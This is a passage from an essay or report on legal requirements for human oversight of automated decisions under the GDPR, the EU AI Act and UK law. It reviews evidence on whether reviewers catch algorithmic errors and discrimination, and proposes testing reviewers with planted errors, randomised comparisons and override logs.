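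Baum and Laux think Article 14 is the better-designed rule. They read Article 22 as depending on whether a person took part in the decision, which someone can satisfy by approving the output without review, while Article 14 requires people to oversee the system "effectively". The wording does differ in this way, but regulators and courts have reduced the contrast. The guidelines require a competent person with authority to change the result, and the Amsterdam court looked for evidence of what Uber's reviewers had contributed. No court has yet had a similar chance to decide what "effectively" means in practice.

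Courts cannot yet apply Article 14 of the AI Act, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment and credit, and the second is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main general rule in the EU on whether a person must take part in such decisions.

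### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has changed its rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now make most such decisions without needing one of the three exceptions, but they must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

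These safeguards apply only when meaningful involvement is missing. Under the Act, one must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and the government may define by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend, what she must read or how often she should disagree.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines what this means for systems that treat uncertain predictions differently from confident ones. One such method, selective friction, still shows the reviewer a prediction when it is uncertain, but slows her down or gives her extra information. Another hides the uncertain prediction, so she has to decide without it.

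Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and its model has low confidence in its predictions for 200. With the second method, staff decide those 200 for themselves, which probably counts as meaningful involvement. But they may still approve the other 800 predictions at a glance, and the method does nothing to catch any high-confidence errors among them. The Act applies to each decision, so the care staff take over the 200 doesn't count towards the other 800.

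A formal review can therefore leave the applicant worse off than no review. The applicant can demand that a person look at a refusal if the lender admits it was automated. But if the lender claims that a clerk was meaningfully involved, she loses the Act's safeguards unless she can show otherwise, and she has little access to evidence of what the clerk did. *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that friction could become a compliance device in this way. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* argues that a review requested after an automated decision also needs meaningful human input, or the person could challenge its result on the same grounds as the original decision.

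### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such laws rest on a mistaken assumption. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments use algorithms that can do serious harm, and many policies try to prevent it by requiring human oversight.
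2. That protects people only if overseers can do what the policies expect, such as recognising bad outputs and correcting them.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this.
4. The requirement therefore leaves the algorithm's faults largely in place.
5. It also makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

He concludes that these policies can help to legitimise algorithms that governments should have repaired or rejected.

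The third step is too strong if it means that overseers always fail. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than the algorithm, which supports Green. But the Dane County judge did at least as well as the formula, and the Colorado teams used a risk score to choose cases better without following it closely. The argument still holds if oversight works in some places and fails in others, because a law based on the assumption that it works can then allow a harmful system.

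The fifth step is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the promise of human oversight. Poland is a plausible example, since the ministry presented the profiles as advice but clerks rarely changed them. Uber also pointed to its reviewers when drivers objected to its software. Neither case proves that anyone adopted the system because it had human reviewers.

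Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts an algorithm. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and have empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public must then have a chance to review this justification, and a democratic body must approve it.

Suppose a welfare office wants to use a score that predicts fraud. It would first have to explain why prediction is a suitable basis for investigating people, then test whether its caseworkers can recognise wrong scores. If they could not, the office would have to find another safeguard or give up the plan. Under many existing policies, it could adopt the score first and assign a caseworker to approve the results.

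This would stop some bad systems early, but caseworkers who do well in a trial may do worse two years later, when they have more cases and trust the score more. Elected representatives can also approve a harmful tool because it is popular. No general approval can help a person whose file contains someone else's criminal record. That person still needs somebody who can look at the case and change the result.

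### Two defences of human oversight

One reply to Green is that people often oversee algorithms badly because organisations design the job badly. Reviewers may do better with time, independent information and permission to disagree. Green could accept much of this, because the first stage of his proposal allows human oversight when evidence supports it. He mainly objects to policies that require a reviewer without testing what the reviewer can do.

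Better design also has a limit, because meaningful human input becomes very difficult when an organisation legitimately expects the system to outperform people. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* makes this point and argues for building systems in which people can add something to the machine's results. A benefits officer may add something by asking about a missing payslip, but probably not by rereading the data that the model has already used.

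The other reply is that human involvement may matter to the person affected even if it does not improve accuracy. Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied how people judge joint decisions by humans and algorithms. The decision-maker's profile affected how capable and honest people thought the decision-maker was, which affected how fair they considered the decision. The type of model and the source of its data did not have the same effect on their impressions.

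This is evidence about what people perceive, and perceptions can mislead. If applicants trust a decision because an experienced official signed it, but the official never opened the file, their trust is an example of the false security that Green describes. The stronger form of the reply is that a reviewer can hear an objection, explain the reasons and take responsibility for the result. An applicant may reasonably value these things even if she loses. But they require a conversation or at least a considered answer, and the three Uber drivers whose claims succeeded had received neither.

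### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Laws on oversight also rely on people to prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers do so. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

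Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who used the fair system made choices with less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In this experiment, changing the recommendations worked better than relying on people to override them.

In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. This suggests that training people to recognise discrimination would not be enough, because employees also need to know that their employer wants them to act when they see it.

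Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 qualified men and 45 of 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees one rejected woman has no obvious reason to object, since the system also rejected 40 of the men. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the groups, which a recruiter reviewing files one by one can't easily do. An employer that wants to prevent discrimination should check the system's overall results before relying on individual reviewers to correct them.

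No real applicant gained or lost anything in the experiment, so the professionals might behave differently at work. They might take more care over real people, or less because of time pressure. Still, its participants do these jobs, which makes the experiment more relevant to the AI Act than most laboratory studies of advice.

### Planting errors

Stand-down drills can show whether staff can stop an agent, but they are a poor test of whether a reviewer recognises a wrong decision. The most direct test of that is to plant known errors in the normal workload, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for agents' requests. The organisation must ensure that no planted decision affects a real person, for instance by using invented applicants.

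The test also needs outputs known to be correct. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 of 50 planted errors and wrongly changes 10 of 200 correct outputs. She overrides 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, a ratio of 12. By the break-even condition, she would raise the accuracy of a system that is wrong 10% of the time, where the ratio must exceed 9, but lower the accuracy of one that is wrong 5% of the time, where it must exceed 19.

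Even 250 test cases leave much uncertainty. With 10 mistakes in 200, her true rate of false overrides could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 9%. If the 60% is exact, her ratio could be between about 7 and 25, so the test would not show whether she improves either system. An organisation could combine results from many reviewers, but the average might hide a few who do harm, as it would have among the bail judges.

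Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake the tester thought to include. A tester may insert a wrong income or a missing document but not think of an error caused by a new housing rule. Planted errors may also be so common that they make reviewers unusually watchful. If one case in ten is planted, reviewers will expect mistakes more often than in normal work, where perhaps one case in 500 is wrong.

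Testers can adapt the method to detect discrimination. They give two groups of reviewers the same file and the same recommendation to reject, but put a man's name on one group's file and a woman's name on the other's. If reviewers override the man's rejection more often, their oversight adds its own bias. To test whether reviewers correct a biased system, testers can pair the woman's file with a rejection and the man's with an offer, then measure how often reviewers override each recommendation.

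### Comparing results with and without the reviewer

A second method is to measure whether oversight improves decisions. The clearest version randomly assigns cases to three groups. In the first, the system's output stands. In the second, a reviewer sees the output and may change it. In the third, the reviewer decides without the system. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the reviewer improves on the system's decisions, and comparing the last two shows whether seeing the output helps her make better ones.

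The trials in Colorado and Dane County had no group in which the system's output was final. That group matters most for testing oversight, but it is the hardest to create because making the output final in serious cases could violate Article 22 or expose people to errors that a reviewer would have caught.

An organisation can avoid this by recording the system's output before the reviewer sees it. Independent experts then judge the cases where the final decision differed from the output, without knowing which came from the computer. Suppose a reviewer changes 60 of 1,000 outputs, and the experts find that 35 changes corrected an error, 20 created one and five replaced one wrong decision with another. Her changes produce a net gain of 15 correct decisions, raising accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The experts can calculate this without examining the other 940 cases, because the output and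 the final decision were the same, but they need to examine a sample of those cases to estimate how many errors she missed.

Comparing outcomes counts false overrides as well as repairs, so it comes closest to measuring whether oversight does any good. But it doesn't show why a reviewer failed, and a rare disaster may never occur during the study. It can also need many cases. A randomised trial needs about 3,200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% at the usual significance level. Some outcomes are also missing, a problem known as selective labels. For example, nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Expert judgement fills that gap only if the experts are better than the reviewers and don't share their mistakes.

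### Keeping records of overrides

Records are the easiest evidence to collect, and an organisation can keep them for every case. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends logging three things: the model's entropy, whether the system prompted the reviewer to take more care, and whether she agreed with the prediction and why. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction, it is highest when the model gives each answer a probability of 50% and close to zero when it gives one of them 99%. With these records, a manager could see whether reviewers disagree more often when entropy is high, and whether they ever disagree when it is low.

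It also helps to record which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. A reviewer who approved a 30-page file after 20 seconds did not read it, although keeping it open for ten minutes would not prove that she had. Records can also show that one office has stopped making changes, or that staff override refusals mostly for one group of applicants.

As in Poland, an override rate alone cannot show whether the changes were right, and the log omits changes that staff make by adjusting the inputs. If the software requires a reason only for changes, staff may avoid making them or choose the first reason listed. Also asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases where staff accept the output would make the burden more equal.

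Despite these limits, good records might have helped Uber in Amsterdam. It told the court what its protocols required, but could not show how its employees had affected the decisions. For example, a log might have recorded that the software flagged 1,000 drivers and the team cleared 200, mostly after speaking to the driver or checking a trip record that the software had not used. That would have shown that the reviewers could change the result and sometimes did, though it would not have proved that the other 800 drivers had committed fraud or that anyone had considered the three drivers' cases properly.
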